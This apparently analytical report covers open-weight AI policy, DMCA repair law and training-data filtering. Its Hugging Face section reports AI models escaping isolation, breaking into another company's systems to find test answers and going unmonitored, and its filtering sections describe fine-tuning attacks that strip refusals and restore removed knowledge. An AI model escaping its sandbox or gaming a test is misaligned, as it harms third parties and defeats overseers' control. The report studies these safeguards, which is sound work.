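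The signatories argue that open weights create competition, let customers keep control of their data, and let a hospital or start-up use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid premature restrictions. They concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

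Their main safety argument is that closed models can be breached, misused or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They write that relying on a few of these models results in "a small number of single points of failure".

Many of the signatories would profit from more open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI run the models for customers. That is a reason to check their argument against events, and an unusually relevant one had just occurred.

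### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and begun to contain it, but didn't know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had weakened their refusals and left out the classifiers it uses to screen customers' requests. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got around the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but most of the activity came from a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

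The breach supports the signatories' claim that closed models can fail unseen. Nobody outside OpenAI could have examined the research model beforehand, and people inside the company also missed the danger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says one team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related incident in July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI's security alert about the models came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the breach public.

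The incident is weaker evidence that keeping the model closed caused the failure. OpenAI already had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Publishing the weights would not have provided that monitoring. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access. Had the weights been published, these steps would not have stopped copies on other people's machines.

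The breach also did not interrupt OpenAI's service to its customers, and a buyer would usually take "single point of failure" to mean something that can cause such an interruption. The suspension of Fable 5 a month earlier is a better example.

Hugging Face's investigation supports the letter more strongly. The company first tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. Brookings quotes Hugging Face as naming Claude Opus and Fable. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen passwords in the records were not sent outside the company.

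A company that relied entirely on those hosted models would have lost their help when it needed it. Adding a second hosted provider might not have solved the problem, since providers screen for similar material. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Joining earlier might have prevented the difficulty, but a company can't always foresee that it will need approval, which it doesn't need to run GLM-5.2.

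The breach also exposed a point of failure in the open system, because many developers get their models from Hugging Face. The company found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with public models, but if they had, altered files could have reached people who had chosen open weights to avoid depending on one supplier. Those people would have been safe only if they had an earlier copy or compared the new file with one they trusted.

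### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published as its position on open-weight models. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. He argued that banning US businesses from using them would not prevent misuse, since those who want to cause harm are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

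Amodei wants three other measures: tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would work only if they were global, so China would have to agree to them. Amodei thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, because China would also benefit from preventing them.

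Amodei accepted the letter's points about access and customer control, and agreed that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disagreed with the signatories about safety. They believe wide access helps people develop safeguards and defend themselves, while he thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

Amodei's main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, but a defence would take years to develop and distribute, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Amodei presents this as a worry that tests still need to settle.

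The letter's argument about defenders covers cybersecurity but not biology, so both sides could be right. Hugging Face could close the flaws in its own systems and replace its stolen passwords within days. Nobody can protect a population from a new virus that way, even with the same model the attacker used. Defenders aren't guaranteed an advantage in cybersecurity either. Hugging Face has skilled staff and its own chips, but a small company under the same attack might have neither.

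Researchers developed TAR and the other defences against tampering because they could experiment on open models, but anyone who wants to remove a defence can experiment on the same models. The case for openness is therefore stronger, and Amodei's weaker, where defenders can act quickly on what they learn.

### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

When Anthropic refused to sign the letter, critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* makes a similar charge against unnamed companies. It argues that start-ups would have to buy from a few providers, "with pricing set by the very incumbents advocating for restrictions". Brookings warns that a market dominated by a few closed providers could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to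 keep out competitors.

The charge combines a claim about a rule's effects with a claim about its supporters' motives. To prove the first, critics would have to show that the rule burdens smaller or more open rivals more than it burdens established companies, and that a less burdensome rule would provide the same safety. To prove the second, they would need evidence such as internal documents, or a record of the supporters backing safety rules only when those rules hurt competitors. Sacks, the Open Source Initiative and Brookings have good reasons to be suspicious, but none of their statements includes evidence of that kind.

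Some evidence suggests otherwise. Amodei opposed a ban, though he acknowledged that it would shield US AI companies from competition. Google and OpenAI, which also sell closed models, signed the letter. Investors seem to have expected Kimi K3 to hurt other Chinese developers most. Taboga reports that shares in Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, fell by 35% around Kimi K3's launch, while contracts tied to the future share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 2% and 5%. Those contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may be unreliable, and other news was moving the markets at the time. But if the closed companies are well protected by their customers, products and data, they need a ban less.

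The measures that Amodei does support would still burden Anthropic's rivals. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese developers that compete with it on price. Compulsory tests would affect open developers more than closed ones, even if everyone took the same test. If a model did badly, Anthropic could add a classifier and launch it anyway, while an open developer might have to retrain the model or keep it private. This difference is justified if open release increases the danger, and a regulator can examine that question without judging Anthropic's motives.

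Restrictions aimed at China could also help some open developers. CNAS (2026) argues that American companies' growing use of Chinese models is displacing American open-source developers. Reflection is one of the companies that might gain from the restrictions, but it still signed the letter.

Whether small developers bear the cost depends largely on the exemptions. Amodei endorses industry proposals to test only the most capable models, which would exempt those from start-ups and universities that are less capable. This would spare most five-person projects, but perhaps not one that fine-tuned a very capable open model. A threshold based on the cost of training, like the one in SB 1047, would spare that project too.

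Companies that train the largest open models would have to take the tests either way, but they could afford them. Moonshot had annual revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, so the $500,000 in the illustration would be less than 0.2% of it. Failing the test would cost far more, because Moonshot might then be unable to publish a model it had already paid to train.

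## Repair, modification and independent security research

Central control also creates problems for people who repair, modify or test machines. A lock that stops an owner from changing a machine usually stops a repairer too, because the machine can't distinguish a repair from sabotage. In the United States, breaking the lock can be illegal even if the repair is lawful.

### How a lock gets in the way of a repair

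Manufacturers can control changes to a machine they have already sold in several ways:

- *Signed firmware*: The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key, and the machine rejects any version without a valid signature. A repairer who corrects a fault in the firmware can't sign the new version.
- *Paired parts*: The machine keeps a record of its parts and rejects or restricts any others. Even a genuine part from an identical machine may not work until the manufacturer approves it.
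- *Server approval*: The machine contacts the manufacturer's server before it accepts a change. The repair then depends on the manufacturer's consent, and on the server still being there.

Hospitals already deal with such locks. In *US Copyright Office now accepting petitions for DMCA exemptions*, Kerwin (2026), counsel to a trade association of repair companies, describes locks that keep technicians from a medical device's error logs and configuration files. According to Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, the repair company Trimedx reported that it couldn't get the software keys it needed for a repair and had to choose between the manufacturer's expensive service and leaving the device broken.

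Some controls proposed for AI chips would hinder repairers more. For example, a technician who opened FlexHEG's sealed enclosure to replace a faulty component could destroy the chip.

### Section 1201

Copyright law normally concerns whether someone copied or modified a work. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, also restricts bypassing a lock that controls access to the work, as *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) explains. Firmware is a copyrighted work, so a lock on a tractor's firmware can have the same legal protection as a lock on a film. A farmer who bypasses the tractor's lock may violate section 1201 without infringing any copyright.

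Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Applicants have to show that the ban harms, or is likely to harm, people's ability to use a type of work without infringing copyright.

The DMCA also bans supplying tools for breaking locks. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions To Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* notes that the exemption process held every three years can't create exemptions from this ban. A farmer may therefore be allowed to unlock a tractor but have nobody to buy the tool from.

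Current exemptions cover repairing vehicles, consumer devices, medical devices and equipment that shops use to prepare food, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*. None covers repairing data-centre chips. In 2024 NTIA, the federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported an exemption for commercial and industrial equipment generally, but the one adopted that year covered only food preparation equipment.

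Opponents of the medical exemption argued in 2024 that it undermined the Food and Drug Administration's standards for maintaining equipment. The Register of Copyrights replied that the process concerns copyright and that an exemption doesn't excuse anyone from other laws (Federal Register, 2024). By the same reasoning, an exemption for breaking a chip's lock would not allow anyone to export the chip.

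### The request for AI research

In the rulemaking that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss requested an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, which would have included studying whether models produce biased, sexually explicit or infringing material. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) supported an exemption that covered good-faith research beyond security and safety. NTIA also backed the request.

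The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research. Register Shira Perlmutter accepted that trustworthy AI was important but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. Her main reason, quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, was that the harms "arise from third-party control of online platforms" rather than from section 1201. Suzy Wilson, another official, said the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

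Perlmutter's reason is persuasive for hosted models. A provider closes a researcher's account through its control of its own servers, so an exemption from section 1201 would not reopen the account. The office also clarified that common techniques for testing AI do not by themselves violate section 1201. Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne, which had campaigned for the exemption, wrote that the decision reduced researchers' legal risk (*A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*).

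Researchers still have no clear legal protection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security. Other anti-hacking laws may apply too. Suppose a talking toy contains an encrypted model. The exemption for good-faith security research might protect someone who unlocks the toy to test whether a stranger could take it over, but not someone who unlocks it to test whether it insults children of some races. If the toy used an open-weight model, the second researcher could download the model and test it without breaking any lock.

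Researchers who study hosted models still depend on providers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about security research, reported in September that Anthropic had paused external safety testing in the same week that Google limited a cybersecurity model to vetted defenders.

The 2024 decision also covered collections of books and films that academics analyse by computer. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended letting researchers at other institutions use a collection on the original institution's server, but not receive a copy, because they might pass it on. Someone deciding whether to host a model or release its weights has to weigh the same risk.

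The next exemptions will take effect in October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announces that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical devices, which needs a full review. That includes the exemption for security research, but there is still none for trustworthiness research. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence and opponents have until 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later.

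The medical exemption is under review even though a federal appeals court upheld it in September 2026. The court ruled that using a device's software to repair the device is fair use, as reported in Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*. Manufacturers then submitted new evidence that they license and sell their servicing software separately from the software that runs the device, so repairers must defend the exemption again.

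### The Wi-Fi router rules of 2015 and 2016

A safety rule can lead a manufacturer to lock far more of a device than the regulator wanted. Modified Wi-Fi devices had interfered with the weather radars that warn airports of dangerous winds, so in 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the US, tightened its rules for Wi-Fi equipment in the 5 GHz band. The new rules required manufacturers to prevent software changes that would take the radio outside its approved frequencies and power.

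The rules covered only the radio, but in guidance issued in March 2015 the FCC asked manufacturers how they kept people from installing "third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". DD-WRT and the open-source OpenWrt replace a router's own firmware. People use such firmware to fix security flaws that the manufacturer no longer patches, to add features, or to study how networks behave. On many routers the same firmware controls the radio, so the easiest way to protect the radio settings was to lock all the firmware.

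In October 2015 about 260 engineers and researchers, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, objected. They wanted manufacturers to publish the radio software so that outsiders could find and fix its faults. In November the FCC said it had never meant to require a general ban on open firmware. It removed the reference to DD-WRT and limited its questions to changes that would break the radio rules.

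TP-Link, a large router manufacturer, confirmed in early 2016 that its new US routers would not accept the open firmware then available, citing the FCC's rules. That August, the company paid $200,000 to settle an FCC investigation into routers that could exceed the agency's power limit. Users could exceed it by changing a country setting in TP-Link's own firmware, so blocking other firmware would not have prevented the problem. In the settlement, TP-Link agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers to let customers install open firmware again.

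The FCC corrected its guidance within eight months, but TP-Link's customers had to wait until the settlement for the company to promise changes. A regulator writing rules for AI chips could avoid this delay by naming the function that needs protection and requiring manufacturers to leave the rest open to change. An exemption from section 1201 is a weaker remedy, because the current one for routers lets owners unlock them to run other software but doesn't oblige the manufacturer to help.

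### 3D printers and gun files

In 2026, legislators in several US states proposed requiring 3D printers to block files for gun parts. The aim is reasonable, since someone who prints a gun at home can avoid a background check and a serial number. A filter could stop some casual users even if skilled ones got around it.

A 3D printer usually receives a long list of movements, so a filter meant to block forbidden objects would have to work out the shape from those movements. Like a chip that checks for forbidden AI models, the filter could miss altered copies or block harmless objects, such as a tube or bracket.

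Many 3D printers run open firmware that their owners can replace. To stop owners from disabling a filter that blocks gun parts, manufacturers would have to lock the firmware, which would also block repairs and improvements unrelated to guns.

The existing exemption for 3D printers would probably not help the owners much. It lets them break locks to use another company's printing materials, and petitioners credit it with expanding the choice of materials. *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that nobody opposed its renewal in 2026. But someone who unlocked a printer to correct a mistaken gun alert would not be doing it to use different material. The exemption for repairing consumer devices might cover them, though perhaps not if the printer was industrial.

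### Used chips, approved models and retired models

Buyers who knew that a working AI chip could stop if its licence issuer closed would pay less for a used one, so the first owner would lose money too.

The law already deals with a similar problem in video games. If a publisher shuts down the server that a game needs, an exemption lets players bypass the server check and keep playing. No current exemption does this for data-centre chips. Even if one did, the owner might have no practical way to unlock a chip with thousands of licence circuits spread across it.

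A better solution is to plan for the issuer's closure before selling the chips. The issuer could leave its signing key with a trustee, who would take over renewals if the issuer closed, though thieves could then steal the key from the trustee as well. The rules could also require the issuer to transfer a licence whenever a lawful owner sells a chip.

Devices that accept only approved models would cause a different problem, because their owners might be unable to correct a model's mistakes. For example, a clinic might have a tablet that examines photographs of skin and runs only models on the manufacturer's list. If the clinic found that the model made more mistakes on dark skin and fine-tuned a copy to correct them, the tablet would reject the new version. If the manufacturer then went bankrupt, the clinic might be stuck with the old mistakes. The exemption for medical repairs might not cover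 replacing the model, and it isn't certain to remain in force. While still in business, the manufacturer could fairly object that a badly fine-tuned model could harm patients. It could address both concerns by offering to test and approve customers' corrections.

Users of a retired hosted model are worse off than players of a discontinued game, because they have no copy to unlock. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would close access to Codex, a model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about 100 academic papers had used Codex, and that nobody could reproduce the papers' results without it. OpenAI then agreed to keep Codex available to researchers.

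Ordinary users have had similar trouble. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after many complaints, and removed it again in February 2026. A provider can have good reasons for retiring a model, such as the cost of running it or faults that a newer model avoids. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring a model back, but the company still decides whether to do so. Someone whose work depends on a particular version can avoid the problem by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy.

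### Locks whose owners hold the key

Locks also protect owners. An attacker who gets into a router may try to install firmware that spies on everyone who uses it, and a signature check makes this much harder. Locks can deter theft as well. Apple introduced a lock in 2013 that makes a stolen iPhone hard to reuse. In the following six months, iPhone robberies fell by 38% in San Francisco and 24% in London, according to figures that New York's attorney general published in 2014, though other causes may have contributed. A stolen AI chip that can't get a licence should likewise be worth less to a thief.

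The manufacturer doesn't have to hold the only key to provide this protection. On many personal computers, the owner can replace the keys that the machine uses to check its software at startup:

1. The owner opens the machine's security settings and puts them into setup mode.
2. The owner creates a pair of keys, stores the public one in the machine and keeps the private one somewhere safe.
3. The owner signs the software they trust, which can include a version that a repairer has modified.
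4. At startup, the machine rejects software without a valid signature.

An attacker on the network can't sign malicious software without the private key, and a password on the security settings makes it harder for a thief to install a new key. But the owner could lose the key or be tricked into signing something harmful. A hospital with its own technicians can probably manage these risks better than most households, which may prefer to leave the manufacturer's keys in place.

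An owner-held key doesn't help a government control the owner, because a smuggler who held a chip's keys could approve firmware without the location check. The government could instead let an outside party hold the key to the location check or the meter, and let the owner hold the key to everything else. That would protect the restricted function without giving the manufacturer a veto over unrelated repairs. Dividing the keys this way would be easiest if the restricted function were in a small, separate component. It would be much harder with a design like FlexHEG, in which everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the controlled processor.

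## Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Nobody has to control access to dangerous knowledge that a model doesn't have. A developer can keep material about dangerous viruses out of the training data, which is called *data filtering*. It can also train a model so that such knowledge collects in one part of the weights, and then delete that part. Either way, the developer finishes the work before anyone downloads the model.

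### Why ignorance is harder to undo than refusal

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to stop the model from refusing. The attacker's training examples don't need to contain the dangerous facts, because those are already in the model. If the model never learned those facts, the attacker has to find them, check them and train the model on them, and an attacker who can do all that has less need for the model.

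Researchers have also tried to erase knowledge from finished models, which is called *post-hoc unlearning*. One common method, RMU, trains a model so that its internal activity becomes close to random when it processes text about the forbidden subject. Much of the knowledge seems to survive this training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. After RMU, the model needed only 50 steps of fine-tuning to predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model did, compared with 325 steps for a model trained without those articles.

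### How the *Deep Ignorance* filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch. They wanted the models to know ordinary biology but not the specialised kind that might help someone make a biological weapon. As a stand-in for truly dangerous text, they used scientific papers on related subjects. Their filter has two stages:

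1. A simple program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained on examples of hazardous and harmless text, reads the remaining documents and removes those it rates as too risky.

According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of its own study, the blocklist has about 6,000 terms and the collection has over 400 million documents. The first stage takes very little computation and clears more than 90% of the documents, so the language model has to check only the rest. Filtering used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model and took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

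O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter skipped the second stage and dropped every document with two or more blocked terms, about 8% of the main training data. Their weak filter used the second stage only in a short final phase of training, where it nearly halved the number of documents removed.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. But none of the models was as capable as the best models of its size, and none had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. A stronger model might lose something that these tests could not detect.

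Measuring what the models didn't know was also difficult, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

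### 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of papers they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also didn't restore the filtered knowledge, though it quickly undid the other defences the researchers tested. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on medical notes is therefore less likely to restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

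The attack is fairly small in absolute terms. It took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which a criminal could rent. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the greater obstacle, since the biology papers and test questions came from a project that cost over $200,000. Dangerous material should be harder to collect than these fairly harmless papers, though one capable group could collect it for everyone else.

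Filtering did much worse in a study that used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with 1 billion weights. The model then needed to train on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This is an easier test than recalling specific facts, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every filter can resist 300 million tokens of training.

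Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to strengthen the filter. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. The attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, but the model became somewhat worse at answering biology questions than with filtering alone.

Another improvement is to remove words and phrases instead of whole documents. A harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph, and a document filter must either remove the whole article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual medical tokens during training. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With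 document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model was slightly worse at biology, but they detected no loss in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model, so developers can combine filtering with refusal training.

Teaching a model false information worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then added these versions to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of hazardous biology, perhaps because the false papers still familiarised them with the subject.

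### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary.

*Circuit breaking*, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material, prevented this. It worked well with filtering, but an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary defeated every combination of defences tested.

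An attacker running a downloaded model can make up for some of the knowledge the filter removed by putting the right papers in the prompt, or by connecting the model to a program that searches for them. A hosted model's safety classifier might catch such material, but the attacker can run a downloaded copy without one.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for dangerous papers could also read them without a model. But a novice might need a model to explain them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, and suspect the same is true of models. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

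### SGTM and GRAM

Filtering depends on labelling documents correctly. Shilov and colleagues report that when the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A looser filter would keep more harmless biology but also let more dangerous text through.

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) trains the model on risky text, but lets text labelled as risky change only a small set of weights reserved for that subject. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero. In the Wikipedia test, an attacker needed 92 million tokens of further training to restore the model's knowledge of biology, as many as with the strictest filter and seven times as many as with RMU. SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

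In July 2026, researchers from AE Studio and Anthropic extended this idea to several subjects at once. They call their method Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM. As Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe it, training works like this:

1. The developer adds extra neurons to every layer of the model, in a separate group, or *module*, for each risky subject.
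2. When the model reads general text, its general weights learn as usual. Sometimes a random module also takes part, so that the model's general ability won't depend on which modules are present.
3. When the model reads about virology, it uses the general weights and the virology module together to predict the text. The virology module always learns from this text, but the general weights learn from it only some of the time.
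4. After training, the developer can delete any of the modules.

In each layer, the output of the general neurons and the modules is a simple sum:

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{0}(h_{\text{in}})+m_1E_1(h_{\text{in}})+m_2E_2(h_{\text{in}})+\dots$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_0$ stands for the general neurons, and $E_1$, $E_2$ and so on are the modules. Each $m$ is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Deleting a module has the same effect as permanently setting its $m$ to 0.

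The more risky text the general weights learn from, the better the model is at virology with the module on, but the more virology it keeps after the developer deletes the module. In the main experiment, the general weights learned from half of the risky text.

### Tests of GRAM

Roland and colleagues measure ability with a *compute ratio*, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.5 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. In a first test on children's stories, a small GRAM model with its aliens module on scored 0.99 on stories about aliens. It scored 0.61 on a topic whose module was off, close to the 0.65 of a model never trained on that topic. Scores don't fall to zero, because general knowledge of language helps with any topic.

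The more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Each subject made up only about 0.25% of the training text. With modules deleted, the model performed about as poorly on the removed subjects as models trained on filtered data, and its general ability stayed close to the ordinary model's. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of five versions, whereas one GRAM run can produce 16, because its four modules can be on or off in any combination.

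The researchers also compared GRAM with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about a forbidden subject. MaxEnt seemed to work until they fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens from that subject, which restored most of the lost ability. GRAM resisted this attack about as well as filtering did. But the attack used far fewer tokens than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

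GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. The filter treated unlabelled text as harmless, so the model learned the risky subjects from it and scored 0.85 on them (lower is better). GRAM scored 0.60, probably because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. Shilov and colleagues measured a similar effect when they tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model. The rest of the model learned only as much from about 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 1 million.

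A score of 0.60 is still far from what a model without the knowledge would get. The missing labels were also random, whereas a real classifier would make more systematic mistakes, such as missing everything in a language it handles poorly. Roland and colleagues list such mistakes among the problems they have yet to study.

They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at each size, and the larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. Larger models also regained less of the removed ability when the researchers fine-tuned them on a fixed amount of text. But in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, so a developer can't assume that a big model with a module deleted is worse at virology than a small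 model that never had one.

A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in most of these tests. The developer trains a model on filtered data and then teaches it each risky subject through a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that can be detached. GRAM did better when several subjects were enabled at once or labels were missing. A developer that wants only one public model and has good labels may need only ordinary filtering.

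### Deleting a module or switching it on

GRAM can support two very different safeguards. One is to delete the virology module before publishing the weights. This safeguard is independent of any later control, because the published model has no virology module to switch back on. An attacker would have to teach the model virology again, so the safeguard's strength depends on how hard that is.

A developer that instead keeps the module and switches it on for vetted customers needs central control. It has to check who the customers are, run the model for them and protect the full weights from theft. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents both options, and gives a vetted biosecurity laboratory as an example of a customer who might have the module on.

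| What the developer does | What outsiders receive | Who must stay in control |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the module, then publishes the weights | A model without the module | Nobody |
| Publishes the full weights with the module switched off | Everything, including the module | Nobody can, since any user can switch it on |
| Hosts the full model and switches the module on for vetted customers | Answers only | The developer |
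| Publishes the rest of the model and sends the module to vetted laboratories | The module, if a laboratory leaks it | The developer and the laboratories, until a copy leaks |

A regulator who hears that a model has an "off switch" for virology should therefore ask whether the published file still contains the module.

Token inoculation, described in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), trains a model to use hazardous knowledge only after a special marker and to refuse otherwise. When the model is hosted, only the provider's software can add the marker, but anyone running an open-weight model could add it themselves. The safeguard therefore needs a central controller, even though the refusals are in the weights.

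### The weak result for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but the filtering had little measurable effect. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and did the same with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. gpt-oss then did about as well on biology as o4-mini.

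Removing half of a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing all of it, because a model can learn the same fact from the half that remains. More thorough filtering has worked better. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. This reduced the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to random guessing, and preserved its useful abilities.

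The gpt-oss result is therefore weak evidence against filtering in general, but a good reason not to accept "we filtered the data" as proof of safety. O'Brien and colleagues found that the developers who mentioned such filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The filters may also have another purpose. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to the future.

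### Skills that are hard to separate

Filtering works best on facts that appear in relatively few documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. For example, removing toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from writing insults, which takes no special knowledge.

Cybersecurity may be harder still, because attackers and defenders often need the same help. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence. The GRAM tests don't settle this, because the cybersecurity module was trained on research papers and the stand-in for dangerous code was Lisp, which is easy to tell apart from more common languages. Attack code often uses the same languages and techniques as ordinary programs. A developer could remove all programming from the training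 data, but few programmers would want the resulting model.

### What biologists lose

Virologists who develop vaccines need much of the knowledge that a filter removes. They could fine-tune a filtered model on their own papers, but Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that this may work less well than including the material in the original training data. Anything the developer does to make it easier for a laboratory to restore the knowledge also makes it easier for an attacker to do so.

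Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users a fully capable one. That would preserve the benefits for approved laboratories, but like other forms of tiered access, it would probably leave out biologists without an institution. Leaving them out may be acceptable if it keeps help with a pandemic weapon out of a public model, but it would be harder to justify if the filter also removed large parts of ordinary medicine.

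### Models that find or work out what is missing

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse requests. They measured how well models predict text, not how much the models would help someone with a real task.

More capable models may also need less information to recover what was filtered out. Rathi and Radford worry that such a model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a handful in the prompt. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of their training data, so a model might piece together dangerous knowledge from documents that each look harmless.

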